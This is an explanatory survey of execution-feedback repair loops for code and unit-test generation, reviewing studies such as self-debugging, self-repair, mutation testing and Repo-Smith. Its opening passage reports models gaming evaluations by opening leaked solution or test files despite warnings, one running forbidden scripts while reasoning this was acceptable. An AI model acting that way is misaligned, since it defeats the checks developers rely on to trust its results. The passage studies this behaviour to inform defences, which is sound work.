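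The easiest defence is to tell the model not to exploit the environment. Roth and colleagues repeated their 89 tasks with increasingly specific warnings. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's exploitation rate from 34.5% to 15.9% and GLM-5.2's from 44.9% to 25.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 5.7% when the warning mentioned an information leak, and to zero when it ruled out opening solution or test files.

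Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, that rise could be due to chance. When the instructions explicitly told the model not to read that folder, it still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks. In one run with the same instruction, GLM-5.2 executed the forbidden scripts and reasoned that this might be acceptable because it had not read them.

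The general warning is the most realistic test, because a developer who knew exactly where the leak was would fix it. Even the models that responded well to that warning opened the files in a substantial share of tasks, so instructions can supplement an isolated grader but cannot replace it.

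## Using execution feedback to repair code

A filter discards any output that fails its check. The developer can instead show the failure to the model and ask for a corrected version, which may save an output that was nearly right. This is called a repair loop. Suppose a model writes the `fee` function with `age <= 18`, so that 18-year-olds enter free. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Run the function on the tests. `fee(18)` returns 0, but a test expects 10.
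2. Collect the failed assertion, or the error message if the program crashed.
3. Show the model the task, its code and the result, and ask for a new version.
4. Run all the tests again, because the change may have broken something that worked.
5. Stop when every test passes or when the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The developer has to decide how much to tell the model about the failure, whose tests to use, and how many rounds to allow. The repair loop stops at the first version that passes, so it can end with a wrong program if the tests are weak. A failed assertion also reveals the expected result, which a model could copy into its code, so the final score should come from hidden tests. Repairing the code doesn't update the original reasoning trace, which is why Repo-Smith's loop rewrites the trace as well.

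### What to show the model

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of feedback, using examples of debugging in the prompt and no further training. One task was to translate 560 C++ functions into Python, with all ten of a function's tests in the prompt. Another was MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with one test in the prompt and two hidden. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-4 and by Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for code.

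| Feedback | Translation, Codex | Translation, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Right or wrong, using the tests | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and the model's explanation of its code | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Right or wrong, without running the tests | 83.4 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 76.0 |

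Codex gained the most from simply being told that its code was wrong. In code translation, GPT-4 gained more from seeing the test results. Asking the model to explain its code added little. Between 60 and 70% of the successful repairs fixed a wrong output rather than a crash, usually in a program that was already close to correct.

In the last row, the model judged its own code without running it. Most of the gains shrank, and Codex did worse on MBPP than with no debugging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models also struggled to correct their answers on reasoning tasks more generally without outside feedback, and that their performance sometimes fell when they tried.

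A repair loop can also carry lessons from one attempt to the next. In *Reflexion* (Shinn and Berman, 2023), the model writes a short reflection on each failure and keeps it in memory for later attempts. It solved 91% of HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4, the previous best. However, hidden tests decided which programs needed repair, so the model never had to reconsider a program that was already right. The result shows how well repair can work when a reliable check identifies the failures.

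A few rounds are usually enough. Chen, Lin and colleagues allowed ten, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

### Repair or a fresh attempt

Each repair takes at least one more call to the model, which the developer could use to generate a new program instead. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with generating new programs on equal budgets. A model that writes *n* programs and then makes *m* repairs to each produces *n* + *nm* programs, so they compared this with *n* + *nm* independent attempts. They counted a problem as solved if any program passed all the tests for that problem.

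On 300 problems from APPS, a set of interview and competition problems, repair worked better for GPT-4 when it was spread over more first attempts. With ten first attempts and one repair of each, the pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent attempts. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent attempts. Several different first attempts make it more likely that one is close enough to correct for a repair to work, whereas ten repairs of a program that is far from correct may all fail.

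Overall, repair improved GPT-4's pass rate on APPS by at most 8% and barely helped GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% on the hardest problems. Counting programs leaves out the text a model writes to explain each error, but the overall trends were the same when Olausson and colleagues counted tokens instead.

A repair can be worthwhile even if it succeeds less often than an average first attempt, because the problems that reach the repair stage are harder than average. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 easier problems and a 10% chance of solving each of 50 harder ones. On average it solves 45 and fails 55, of which 10 are easier and 45 harder. A second independent attempt at those 55 would solve 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 45 = 12.5 of them, or about 23%. A repair that uses the same amount of compute is the better choice if it fixes more than that.

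Olausson and colleagues suspected that models repaired code poorly because they misdiagnosed their own mistakes. To test this, they had 16 programmers explain what was wrong with 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then tried to repair the programs using either those explanations or its own. Its repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. On competition problems, the figures were 3.7% and 14.7%.

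GPT-4 gave obviously inaccurate explanations in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. Only the programmers sometimes expressed doubt. Weaker models also made better repairs when a stronger model explained the fault. The experiment shows that a model given a reliable failure message can still make a bad repair if it misunderstands the cause, though newer models probably diagnose their errors better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

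### When the model writes its own tests

A developer may have a description of a new problem but no tests. The model can write both the program and the tests, but then a failed test may be due to an error in either one. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects repair.

Each of four models wrote a program and ten tests from the same description. If the program failed any of these tests, the model could revise it, for up to two rounds. The benchmark's tests then scored the result. A preprint of the same study also reports repairs guided by correct tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests, after two rounds:

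| Model | First attempt | Correct tests, failure details | Own tests, failure details | Own tests, pass or fail only | Own test inputs, variable values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 82.3 |

Every model's results improved with correct tests and worsened with the model's own tests. Claude gained 5.5 percentage points with correct tests and lost 9.7 with its own.

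In one example from the study, the task is to shift the digits of a number to the right, or reverse them if the shift is larger than the number of digits. For 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returns "54321", but the model's own test lists "51234" as the expected output. If the model changes the program to pass this test, it will break code that handled this case correctly. The program does have a bug, because it also reverses the digits when the shift equals the number of digits, but the failed test doesn't expose it.

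Wrong tests are common enough to matter because a single one is enough to reject a correct program. On HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were right, but only 59% of its test suites had no errors. Its tests rejected 43% of its programs, or roughly 71, of which about 55 were correct and 16 were wrong.

Failure details did more harm than a plain pass or fail result, probably because a wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong target. Chen, Tao and colleagues therefore tried showing the model the test input and a record of the execution, but not the expected output or whether the test had passed. The record gave the variables' values before and after each block, a stretch of code with one entry and one exit. The model had to decide for itself whether the program matched the description.

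For the faulty `fee(18)`, such a record would show that `age` was 18, the condition was true and the function returned 0. The model would have to detect that this contradicts the rule for visitors under 18. This approach keeps the input, which is the more reliable part of a self-written test. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid.

The variable values avoided most of the damage but fixed few programs. On HumanEval+, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.6 points, or one problem. On LiveCodeBench, all four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points. GPT-4o gained 3.1 points there from the pass-or-fail message, so variable values were not always the better choice.

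### When a retry helps

A retry can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) derives how accurate a check must be for retries to fix more answers than they spoil.

Suppose a check flags *N* answers and the developer replaces every one with a retry. Let π be the check's precision, meaning the share of flagged answers that are really wrong. Let *R* be the share of those wrong answers that the retry repairs, and *D* the share of flagged right answers that it damages. There are π*N* flagged wrong answers, so the retries gain π*NR* right answers. They lose (1 − π)*ND*. The net change is:

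$$\Delta = N\big(\pi R - (1-\pi)D\big)$$

This is positive when π*R* is larger than (1 − π)*D*, or equivalently when:

$$\pi > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

If retries fix wrong programs and break right ones at the same rate, more than half of the flags must be correct for retrying to produce a net gain. If the tests never reject a right program, the share of correct flags, π, is 1 and any repair is a gain. Correct tests are therefore much safer than self-written ones, which may reject right programs.

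Hegde measured these rates for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. A detector that used the equations in each trace, among other signals, flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right (87.6% precision). The retries repaired 58 wrong answers (*R* = 12.3%) and damaged 50 right ones (*D* = 74.6%). The detector's precision was just above the 85.9% threshold these rates imply, and the net gain of 8 questions could be due to chance. A separate probe that changed a number in the question did not lead to a significant improvement either.

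With the same number of retries and the same repair rate, a perfect detector would have gained about 66 questions. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have gained about as many. Both are rough estimates, because a different detector would flag different failures, which might be easier or harder to repair.

The repair rate was low because most failed traces contained little that a repair could reuse. In about two thirds of the failed traces, every equation was true but the model had misread the question or chosen the wrong plan. At most 16% had a correct beginning followed by a false equation. For the rest, a repair was effectively a new attempt at a question the model had just failed.

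LLaMA-2-7B-chat is an old, weak model that answered only 27.8% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. Its measured rates are a poor guide to current models, which may well repair more and damage less. The condition is arithmetic, so it applies to any model as long as the developer measures *R* and *D* on the answers the check flags.

It also helps to explain the results with self-written tests. Rearranged, the condition requires *R* to exceed *D*(1 − π)/π. The precision of GPT-4o's tests follows from the numbers of right and wrong programs they rejected, and the last two columns give the change in its score, in percentage points, after one round:

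| Problems | Rejected programs that were wrong | *R* must exceed | Pass or fail only | Failure details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 13% | 6.4 × *D* | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 23% | 3.4 × *D* | −0.6 | −3.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 70% | 0.43 × *D* | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 94% | 0.07 × *D* | 0.0 | +2.6 |

On harder problems, a larger share of the rejected programs are wrong, so a retry is less likely to break a correct one. On easy problems, most rejected programs are correct, so to break even a model must repair wrong programs at several times the rate at which it breaks correct ones. The small gain from pass-or-fail feedback on the easy problems suggests that GPT-4o broke very few of its correct programs. With failure details on HumanEval+, it solved six fewer problems than before the retry, so it must have broken at least six of the 55 correct programs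 that its tests had rejected.

A stronger model may therefore gain less from testing its own programs, unless its tests improve too. Keeping only tests on which several independent solutions agree, as Thakur and colleagues do, can raise the tests' precision, but this fails when the solutions share a mistake.

### Repairing tests until they kill a mutant

When a model writes a test, running the test on the original code and on a mutant gives feedback that does not depend on the model's own expectations, provided the original code is correct.

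Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, examined whether a model writes better tests if it has to reason explicitly about the mutant. Scientific Debugging imitates a scientist's procedure. For the mutant of `fee` that uses `<=`, it could go like this:

1. The model states a hypothesis, such as "at age 18 the original returns 10 and the mutant returns 0".
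2. It writes an experiment that calls the function and prints the result. A program runs this separately on the original and the mutant.
3. The model writes a conclusion from the two results.
4. If they differ, it turns the experiment into a test. Otherwise it forms a new hypothesis.

Straubinger and colleagues compared this with a single request for a test and with a plain repair loop, in which the model revises a test that did not kill its mutant. They used GPT-4o-mini on 7,380 mutants from ten Python projects, with at most ten rounds per mutant.

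| Method | Mutation score | Average rounds to a successful test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | about 60% | 1 | $5 |
| Plain repair loop | about 80% | 2.5 | $37 |
| Scientific Debugging | about 80% | 3.5 | $52 |
| Scientific Debugging with a worked example | about 80% | 3.6 | $59 |

Repeated attempts raised the mutation score, but explicit hypotheses did not raise it further. The hypotheses added about one round because the instructions asked for an experiment before a test, and they cost at least 40% more. But they leave a record of specific predictions that a developer can compare with what the code did. A larger model might make better use of the procedure.

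The explanations were unreliable when a model claimed that a mutant was equivalent. At least one method made this claim about each of 2,427 mutants. Tests aimed at those mutants killed 1,086 of them, and tests written for other mutants killed another 599. The researchers inspected 122 of the remaining 742 and found that simple tests could kill 98. They estimate that about 146 of the 2,427, or 6%, were really equivalent. A loop that stopped whenever the model claimed equivalence would have abandoned many mutants that tests could kill.

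In about a third of cases, the model also misunderstood the set-up and wrote tests that tried to call the original and the mutant together, although each test would run on only one of them. When a test failed, the model often made it longer or more complicated without fixing the underlying problem.

### One agent against another

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, which keeps adding new mutants, whereas Scientific Debugging uses a fixed set. One agent writes tests, and another writes mutants that each change a single line. After each run, the testing agent sees the surviving mutants and writes tests to kill them. The mutant agent then adds mutants on lines where earlier ones survived and on lines that the tests do not reach. The testing agent always has the last turn.

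If a new test does not compile or run, the system first applies six fixed rules, such as adding a missing semicolon. If these don't work, the system gives the error to a model, which has up to ten rounds to repair the test. The system discards the test if it still does not compile or run.

Mutants can guide the writing of tests, as they did for a layout function in the chart library JFreeChart. The function failed when the left block was wider than its container, a case that neither the first tests nor four rival tools covered. Two of the 70 mutants disabled or reversed the safeguard against this case, and both survived. Given these mutants, the testing agent wrote a test with an oversized left block, which exposed the real bug.

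Chang and colleagues evaluated AdverTest on 200 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it detected 66.6%, compared with 61.4% for HITS, the best rival based on a language model, and 44.4% for EvoSuite, although EvoSuite's tests had the highest coverage. AdverTest cost $0.27 per method, compared with $0.41 for HITS.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. They used 50 of the bugs and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B:

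| Version | Bugs detected, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 27 |
| Mutants from a rule-based tool | 23 |
| Testing agent knows that mutants survived, but not which | 20 |
| Testing agent sees unreached lines instead of mutants | 17 |
| No loop, first tests only | 13 |

The feedback loop itself made the largest difference. Showing the agent which lines its tests hadn't reached gave slightly higher coverage than telling it vaguely that some mutants had survived, but the resulting tests detected fewer bugs. Using model-written mutants instead of rule-based ones changed the number of bugs detected by only four, which is too few to establish how much the model-written mutants add.

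The system always worked from the corrected code, and the buggy version was used only to score the tests. The results therefore measure how well the tests would catch the bug if it returned, not how well they would find it in unfixed code. The corrected code can also reveal the bug. In a smaller experiment on 12 recent Python bugs, one helpful mutant changed an error-handling clause that existed only because of the fix.

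In that experiment, the standard system detected seven of the 12 bugs. Many lines relevant to the bugs had no mutants even though the tests ran them, so nothing prompted the testing agent to check them more closely. Once the mutant agent also targeted such lines, the system detected 11.

### Training models to use feedback

The loops above use models that were not trained specifically for repair. *RLEF* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to the whole loop. The model writes a program, receives the results of public tests and tries again. The loop ends when the program passes those tests or the model reaches the attempt limit, as explained in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models. The reward depends on whether the final program passes separate hidden tests.

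In Hegde's terms, this training aims to raise the repair rate rather than the precision of the check. In experiments on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, trained models used feedback effectively over several attempts.

Training on repairs can also improve a model's first attempt, so it needs the repair loop less often. In *ReflectionCoder*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2025) collected 22,000 sequences in which a model writes code, runs it, analyses the result and corrects any errors. They then fine-tuned other models to produce the final code, hiding more and more of the sequence during training until only the original request remained. They combined these sequences with 156,000 ordinary coding examples.

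A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model trained this way solved 82.9% of HumanEval on the first attempt. DeepSeek's own instruction-tuned version solved 81.1%, and OpenCodeInterpreter, which starts from the same base model and also trains on execution feedback, solved 79.3%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these leads are only three and six problems, and other differences in the training data could explain part of each lead.

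## Repairing unit tests and their reasoning together

Repo-Smith, which Hua and colleagues published in February 2026, repairs a test file and rewrites its reasoning trace after each repair, so the two should still match. If they didn't, a model trained on them would learn to plan one set of tests and write another.

Hua and colleagues expect a reasoning trace to improve gradually if it is included in the loop that repairs the tests, although the loop measures only the tests.

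The model has to write a whole test file for a whole source file. It must work out the imports and write any helper functions as well as choose the test cases, which is much harder than testing one self-contained function. *TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) reports that the best models reach nearly 100% line coverage on an earlier benchmark of small programs. On the paper's own benchmark of files from 11 large Python projects, the best model, GPT-4o, covered only 35.2% of lines.

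### Why the trace has to come first

Hua and colleagues decided not to add traces to developers' finished tests after the nilearn trial, in which DeepSeek-R1's trace used a test file it should have ignored.

In the trace it wrote from the source file alone, DeepSeek-R1 listed the functions that needed tests, considered which testing framework and libraries to use, and then planned cases for each function. The trace written with the tests in view omitted most of these decisions and included a comment on the length of the reference file.

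Repo-Smith therefore begins by giving DeepSeek-R1 only the source file. The model writes a trace and a first test file, and the loop improves both.

### Choosing what to repair

The source files came from pymethod2test, a collection of about 1.29 million test files from 88,846 Python projects. For each project, the pipeline builds a container with Python 3.10 and installs the packages that the project lists. It skips projects without a working list. In all, 74,518 source files entered the loop. (Hua and colleagues also say that they collected 68,647 pairs of source and test files. Jain and colleagues give exactly that number for the individual tests in TestGenEval, so it is probably a copying error.)

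Each round of the loop works as follows:

1. Run the test file. If it does not run, for example because of a wrong import, repair that first.
2. If it runs, calculate the share of its tests that pass, its line coverage and its mutation score.
3. Divide each of the three by the score of the developers' own test file, the reference.
4. Stop if all three ratios are at least 1.
5. Otherwise, repair whatever has the lowest ratio. The model sees the failure messages, the lines that no test reached, or a mutant that survived.
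6. Merge the reasoning behind the repair into the trace, and start again.

The loop ends after five rounds even if some ratios are still below 1.

Suppose the reference tests all pass, cover 80% of the lines and kill 70% of the mutants. A generated file has a pass rate of 90%, coverage of 60% and a mutation score of 70%. Its ratios to the reference are 0.90, 0.75 and 1.00, so the next repair targets coverage, which has the lowest ratio. Comparing with a reference partly allows for code that is hard to test. It also sets a low target when the developers' own tests are poor. For example, a file that matches a reference with 20% coverage gets no more coverage repairs.

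Hua and colleagues write in their discussion that the pipeline uses these reference tests only for evaluation, but their published algorithm also uses them to choose each repair and to decide when to stop. The pipeline never shows the tests to the model during repair, so they cannot leak into the trace as they did in the nilearn trial. But someone without reference tests would need a different rule, such as fixed targets, and Hua and colleagues did not test one.

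Even with reference tests, the algorithm would divide by zero whenever the developers' test file does not run, because such a file has a pass rate of 0 by definition. More than half of the developers' files did not run in the containers, and the paper does not explain how the pipeline handled those cases.

Like MutGen, the loop treats the source code as correct. Hua and colleagues justify this by saying that the projects are mature and their developers have generally validated the code. But if the code has a bug, the merged trace may contain reasoning that defends the buggy behaviour as correct.

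### Merging the repair into the trace

The paper's example uses `reorder_img`, a nilearn function that rearranges a three-dimensional image's data array so that its axes follow the order x, y, z. Each image comes with a matrix that converts positions in the array into positions in space.

The first trace planned two tests for this function, one with a flipped x-axis and one with a rotated image. Neither test reached the lines that swap axes, so the repair prompt listed those lines. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that it needed an image whose axes were in the wrong order. After a moment of uncertainty about how to permute the matrix, it chose one whose main part is:

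$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column belongs to one axis of the array, and the row of its largest entry shows which direction in space that axis follows. Counting rows from 0, the three axes follow directions 1, 0 and 2. These numbers are not in increasing order, so the function has to swap the first two axes. The swap exchanges the first two columns and puts 2, 3 and 4 on the diagonal. The model's reasoning is therefore correct, and the new test reaches the missing lines for the reason the model gives.

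In the merging step, DeepSeek-R1 receives the original trace, the reasoning behind the repair and the repaired test file. It is then prompted to write one trace that leads to the repaired file, as if it had started from the source code alone. The new trace should mostly keep the structure of the original and mention none of the three inputs.

For `reorder_img`, the merged trace differed from the original in two places. The function's entry in the list of planned tests now mentioned a case that triggers axis swapping. A new item described an image with axis numbers 1, 0 and 2 and the expected result, a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The merged trace no longer included the uncertainty about permuting the matrix.

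Merging keeps the trace short, so the prompt does not grow with every round. Hua and colleagues also argue that editing an existing trace introduces less unnecessary variation than writing a new one from the source file and the finished tests.

That argument is reasonable, but the merging step still shows the model a finished test file. This caused the trouble in the nilearn trial, even though the prompt there had also told the model not to refer to the tests. The danger is smaller here because most of the trace was written before any tests existed, but it remains.

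The paper's commentary on this example describes an unrelated repair, in which the model adds a test for a function that reads CSV files. Someone apparently replaced the example without updating the text.

### What repair did to the test files

Repair made many more of the generated test files usable. The first column of figures in the table gives the percentage of files that ran. The pass rate is the average percentage of tests that passed per file, counting files that did not run as 0.

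| Test files | Ran | Pass rate | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own | 46.03 | 36.82 | 49.23 | 43.33 | 86.70 |
| First attempt | 46.21 | 29.65 | 49.54 | 33.90 | 98.43 |
| After five rounds | 73.17 | 56.60 | 66.75 | 52.90 | 91.90 |
| No mutant repairs | 73.17 | 56.60 | 66.75 | 52.90 | 91.69 |
| No mutant or coverage repairs | 73.17 | 56.07 | 66.04 | 51.56 | 91.63 |
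| Repairs of execution errors only | 73.16 | 42.35 | 58.94 | 41.69 | 96.52 |

Much of the rise in the pass rate comes from files that previously did not run. Among files that ran, the average pass rate (the overall pass rate divided by the share of files that ran) rose from 64% to 77%, compared with 80% for the developers' files. The repaired files are more likely to run than the developers' own, but their tests are no more likely to pass once the files run.

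Hua and colleagues attribute the developers' low scores to the limited quality of existing test collections. The containers probably also contribute, since tests that worked on the developers' machines can fail with a different version of Python or of a library. Some of the loop's benefit may therefore come from adapting tests to the container.

Repairing failed assertions improved correctness the most, raising the pass rate from 42.35 to 56.07. Coverage repairs added half a point to the pass rate and 1.3 points to branch coverage. Mutant repairs did not raise the pass rate, and removing them lowered the mutation score only from 91.90 to 91.69.

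The pipeline keeps the best version of each file from any round, so extra rounds could hardly lower the scores. About 70% of the improvement in the pass rate came in the first two rounds. In later rounds, the average quality of newly repaired files fell slightly, because the easier files had already left the loop.

The comparison with the first attempt does not show how much of the gain comes from feedback rather than from extra attempts. Each file could go through up to five repairs, and the pipeline made about 275,500, an average of 3.7 per file. Hua and colleagues did not compare repair with generating several new test files from scratch and keeping the best. In an equal-budget comparison of that kind, Olausson and colleagues found that repair had only a modest advantage.

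The final collection is also more mixed than its description as 74,518 high-quality examples suggests. About 20,000 of the test files (27%) still do not run. In 39% of the examples, the pipeline kept the first attempt because no repair improved on it or because it already matched the reference. Those examples presumably also keep their original traces, so merging could have improved the reasoning in at most 61% of the collection.

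### Why weak tests get the highest mutation scores

The mutation scores in the table tend to be lower for better tests. DeepSeek-R1's first attempts score 98.43, although fewer than half of them run. Repair improves every other measure but lowers this one, and the developers' tests score lowest. The pattern is stronger on TestGenEval, where an 8-billion-parameter model that Hua and colleagues fine-tuned scored 99.37 and the developers' tests scored about 71.

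These figures differ greatly from those Jain and colleagues obtained on the same benchmark with the same mutation tool, Cosmic Ray. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, killed 18.8% of mutants overall and 29.4% on problems for which it had written at least one passing test.

The most likely explanation is that the suites Hua and colleagues used still contained tests that fail on the original code. One such test can be enough for a perfect score. According to Cosmic Ray's *Theory*, the tool counts a mutant as killed whenever the test suite fails, and according to Cosmic Ray's *Concepts*, a single failing test is enough. The simplified code in Cosmic Ray's *Implementation* does not compare the result with a run on the original program. According to Cosmic Ray's *Tutorial*, users should therefore check first that the suite passes on unmutated code, because the results are otherwise "essentially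 useless".

Jain and colleagues count a kill only if the test passes on the original code. Hua and colleagues do not mention this requirement, but they do not say that they omitted it either, so the explanation remains an inference.

Several results fit the explanation that false kills inflate the mutation score. Repairing failed assertions raised the pass rate by about 14 points and lowered the mutation score by about 5, as one would expect if the repairs removed false kills. The developers' tests scored 86.70 in the containers that the pipeline built automatically, where an average of 0.91 tests per file failed, but only about 71 on TestGenEval, whose creators had fixed the environments by hand until every suite ran.

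Only 7.5% of GPT-4o's test files on TestGenEval passed completely. If every other file had been counted as killing all its mutants, the model's mutation score would have been at least 92.5% instead of 18.8%.

The same fault would explain why mutant repairs achieved so little. The loop tries to improve whichever measure has the lowest ratio to the reference, and a typical first attempt already had a higher mutation score than the developers' tests. In the first round, the loop selected a mutant repair for only 393 of 65,815 files. Over all five rounds, mutant repairs made up about 0.5% of all repairs.

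The loop hardly used mutants, so its results provide little evidence of how useful they are. The mutant repairs it did make were often good. Of the 393 versions they produced in the first round, 43% ended up in the final collection, compared with 20% of the versions that repaired failed assertions. MutGen, which routinely shows the model surviving mutants, improved its tests much more, although it also chose easier code.

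### Training models on the repaired examples

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the collection and evaluated them on TestGenEval. They first removed the benchmark's projects from the training data. Each model wrote one test file per source file.

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters, reached a pass rate of 36.17. That is well above the 27.23 of o4-mini, a compact OpenAI reasoning model now far from the state of the art, but below the 41.79 of DeepSeek-R1, which generated the training data. So the fine-tuned model acquired much of its teacher's skill but did not surpass it, even though execution had corrected many of the teacher's tests.

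To measure what the traces contribute, Hua and colleagues trained each model again on the same tests without them. They also trained the larger model on a filtered collection:

| Training | Ran | Pass rate | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Failed tests per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, with traces | 68.13 | 36.17 | 39.13 | 43.90 | 88.66 | 3.66 |
| 32B, without traces | 63.13 | 31.56 | 37.16 | 27.32 | 69.43 | 2.55 |
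| 32B, with traces, filtered | 71.25 | 34.24 | 41.60 | 43.66 | 96.90 | 4.47 |
| 8B, with traces | 55.00 | 23.77 | 28.82 | 34.26 | 99.37 | 2.18 |
| 8B, without traces | 58.75 | 23.49 | 26.10 | 32.36 | 99.16 | 2.15 |

Without traces, the larger model did worse on every measure of quality, and its branch coverage fell by more than 16 points. The smaller model changed little, and slightly more of its files ran. One possible reason is that the smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder, is an ordinary instruction-following model, so it may have had more to learn from the new traces.

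The fall in branch coverage is the paper's main evidence that traces matter, but there are reasons to doubt it. Line coverage fell by only 2 points in the same comparison. In the other four rows, branch coverage is 2 to 6 points higher than line coverage, but here it is 10 points lower. This is possible, because tests can run most lines while missing many branches, but it is odd enough that someone should repeat the measurement.

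Another branch coverage figure is wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained with traces, one table gives 65.74 and another gives 34.26. The two add up to exactly 100, which suggests that one is the share of branches the tests did not cover. The lower figure is much more plausible as the coverage, because the model's line coverage was only 28.82.

Chance could account for some of the smaller differences. All the execution rates are multiples of 1/160, so the evaluation probably used TestGenEval's smaller version, which has 160 source files. If so, the larger model's 5-point drop in the share of files that ran amounts to eight files.

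Hua and colleagues report significance tests only for the filtered collection, but these give an idea of the noise. In one, a difference of 1.93 points in the pass rate had a p-value of 0.549, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the comparison with and without traces was about as noisy, the larger model's 4.6-point gain from traces is about 1.4 standard errors, too little to rule out chance.

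The filtered collection contained only examples whose test file ran, had a pass rate above 30% and covered more than 30% of the lines. This left 45,598 of the 74,518 examples and raised the average pass rate in the training data from 56.60 to 87.58. However, training on the filtered examples significantly changed only the model's mutation score, which rose from 88.66 to 96.90.

Even that improvement may not be real. Among the three versions of the larger model, the mutation score rises as the number of failed tests per file goes from 2.55 to 3.66 to 4.47. If failing tests count as kills, the filtered model may have scored higher because it wrote more wrong assertions. Wrong assertions could also account for the 19 points that traces seem to add to the mutation score. The smaller model scored 99 with fewer failures per file, so the average number of failures does not fully explain the scores.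 The share of files with at least one failing test would be more informative, but Hua and colleagues do not report it.

They conclude that incorrect examples can still help train a model, perhaps because such examples tend to come from harder tasks. Their result is consistent with this, but the filter also removed 39% of the data, so the gain from better examples may have offset the loss from having fewer of them. Comparing against a model trained on a random 45,598 examples would separate the two effects. The benchmark also has so few files that the experiment could have missed a real change of several points in the pass rate.

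The filtered examples are still useful to a developer with a limited budget. Training on them had no clear disadvantage, and it costs roughly 40% less if the examples are of similar length.

### Whether the reasoning improved

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Hua and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 each source file and its final merged trace and asked it to write only the tests. If the trace contained what had made the repaired tests better, the new tests should have been nearly as good.

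| How DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests | Tests per file | Ran | Pass rate | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, with its own trace | 6.69 | 46.21 | 29.65 | 49.54 | 33.90 |
| From the final merged trace | 7.71 | 41.27 | 23.63 | 52.04 | 35.96 |
| Repaired in the loop | 12.60 | 73.17 | 56.60 | 66.75 | 52.90 |

With the merged traces, the model wrote more tests and covered slightly more code. But fewer of its files ran than on the first attempt, and the pass rate fell by 6 points, or a fifth. (The mutation score for this experiment is given as 91.90, identical to that of the repaired files, which may be another copying error.)

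Hua and colleagues explain that the refined traces plan more test cases and that the model makes more mistakes in carrying them out. That fits the axis-swapping example, where the repair added a case to the plan. Their explanation also means that most of the loop's corrections did not reach the trace in a form the model could use. The loop fixes a wrong import path or expected value in the test file, and the merging step is meant to leave out such debugging details. The merged trace seems to describe what to test better than how to test it correctly.

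This weakens the central argument for the pipeline. The loop measures the test file, which improved greatly, but that improvement counts in the trace's favor only to the extent that the trace caused or contains it. In this experiment, the trace raised coverage modestly and lowered correctness.

The merged traces may still be good training material, because a model that trains on them also sees the corrected tests. The comparison with and without traces does not settle this, since it shows at most that having some trace helps the larger model and does not compare refined traces with the originals. Hua and colleagues did not test the refinement by training a model on the repaired tests with the first-attempt traces attached. They also did not run a control with each trace attached to the wrong test file, which would be useful because Valmeekam and colleagues found that even shuffled traces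 can raise accuracy.

They nevertheless call their traces faithful, though no experiment in the paper measures faithfulness. They inspected traces and test files by hand for a few dozen source files but report no error rate.

A trace is usually called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and the merged traces cannot fully do this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its test for axis swapping because a coverage report showed that some lines had not run. The merged trace presents the same test as part of a plan made from the source code alone. Its reasoning is sound, because the steps are true and lead to that test, but it omits the coverage report that prompted the model to write the test.

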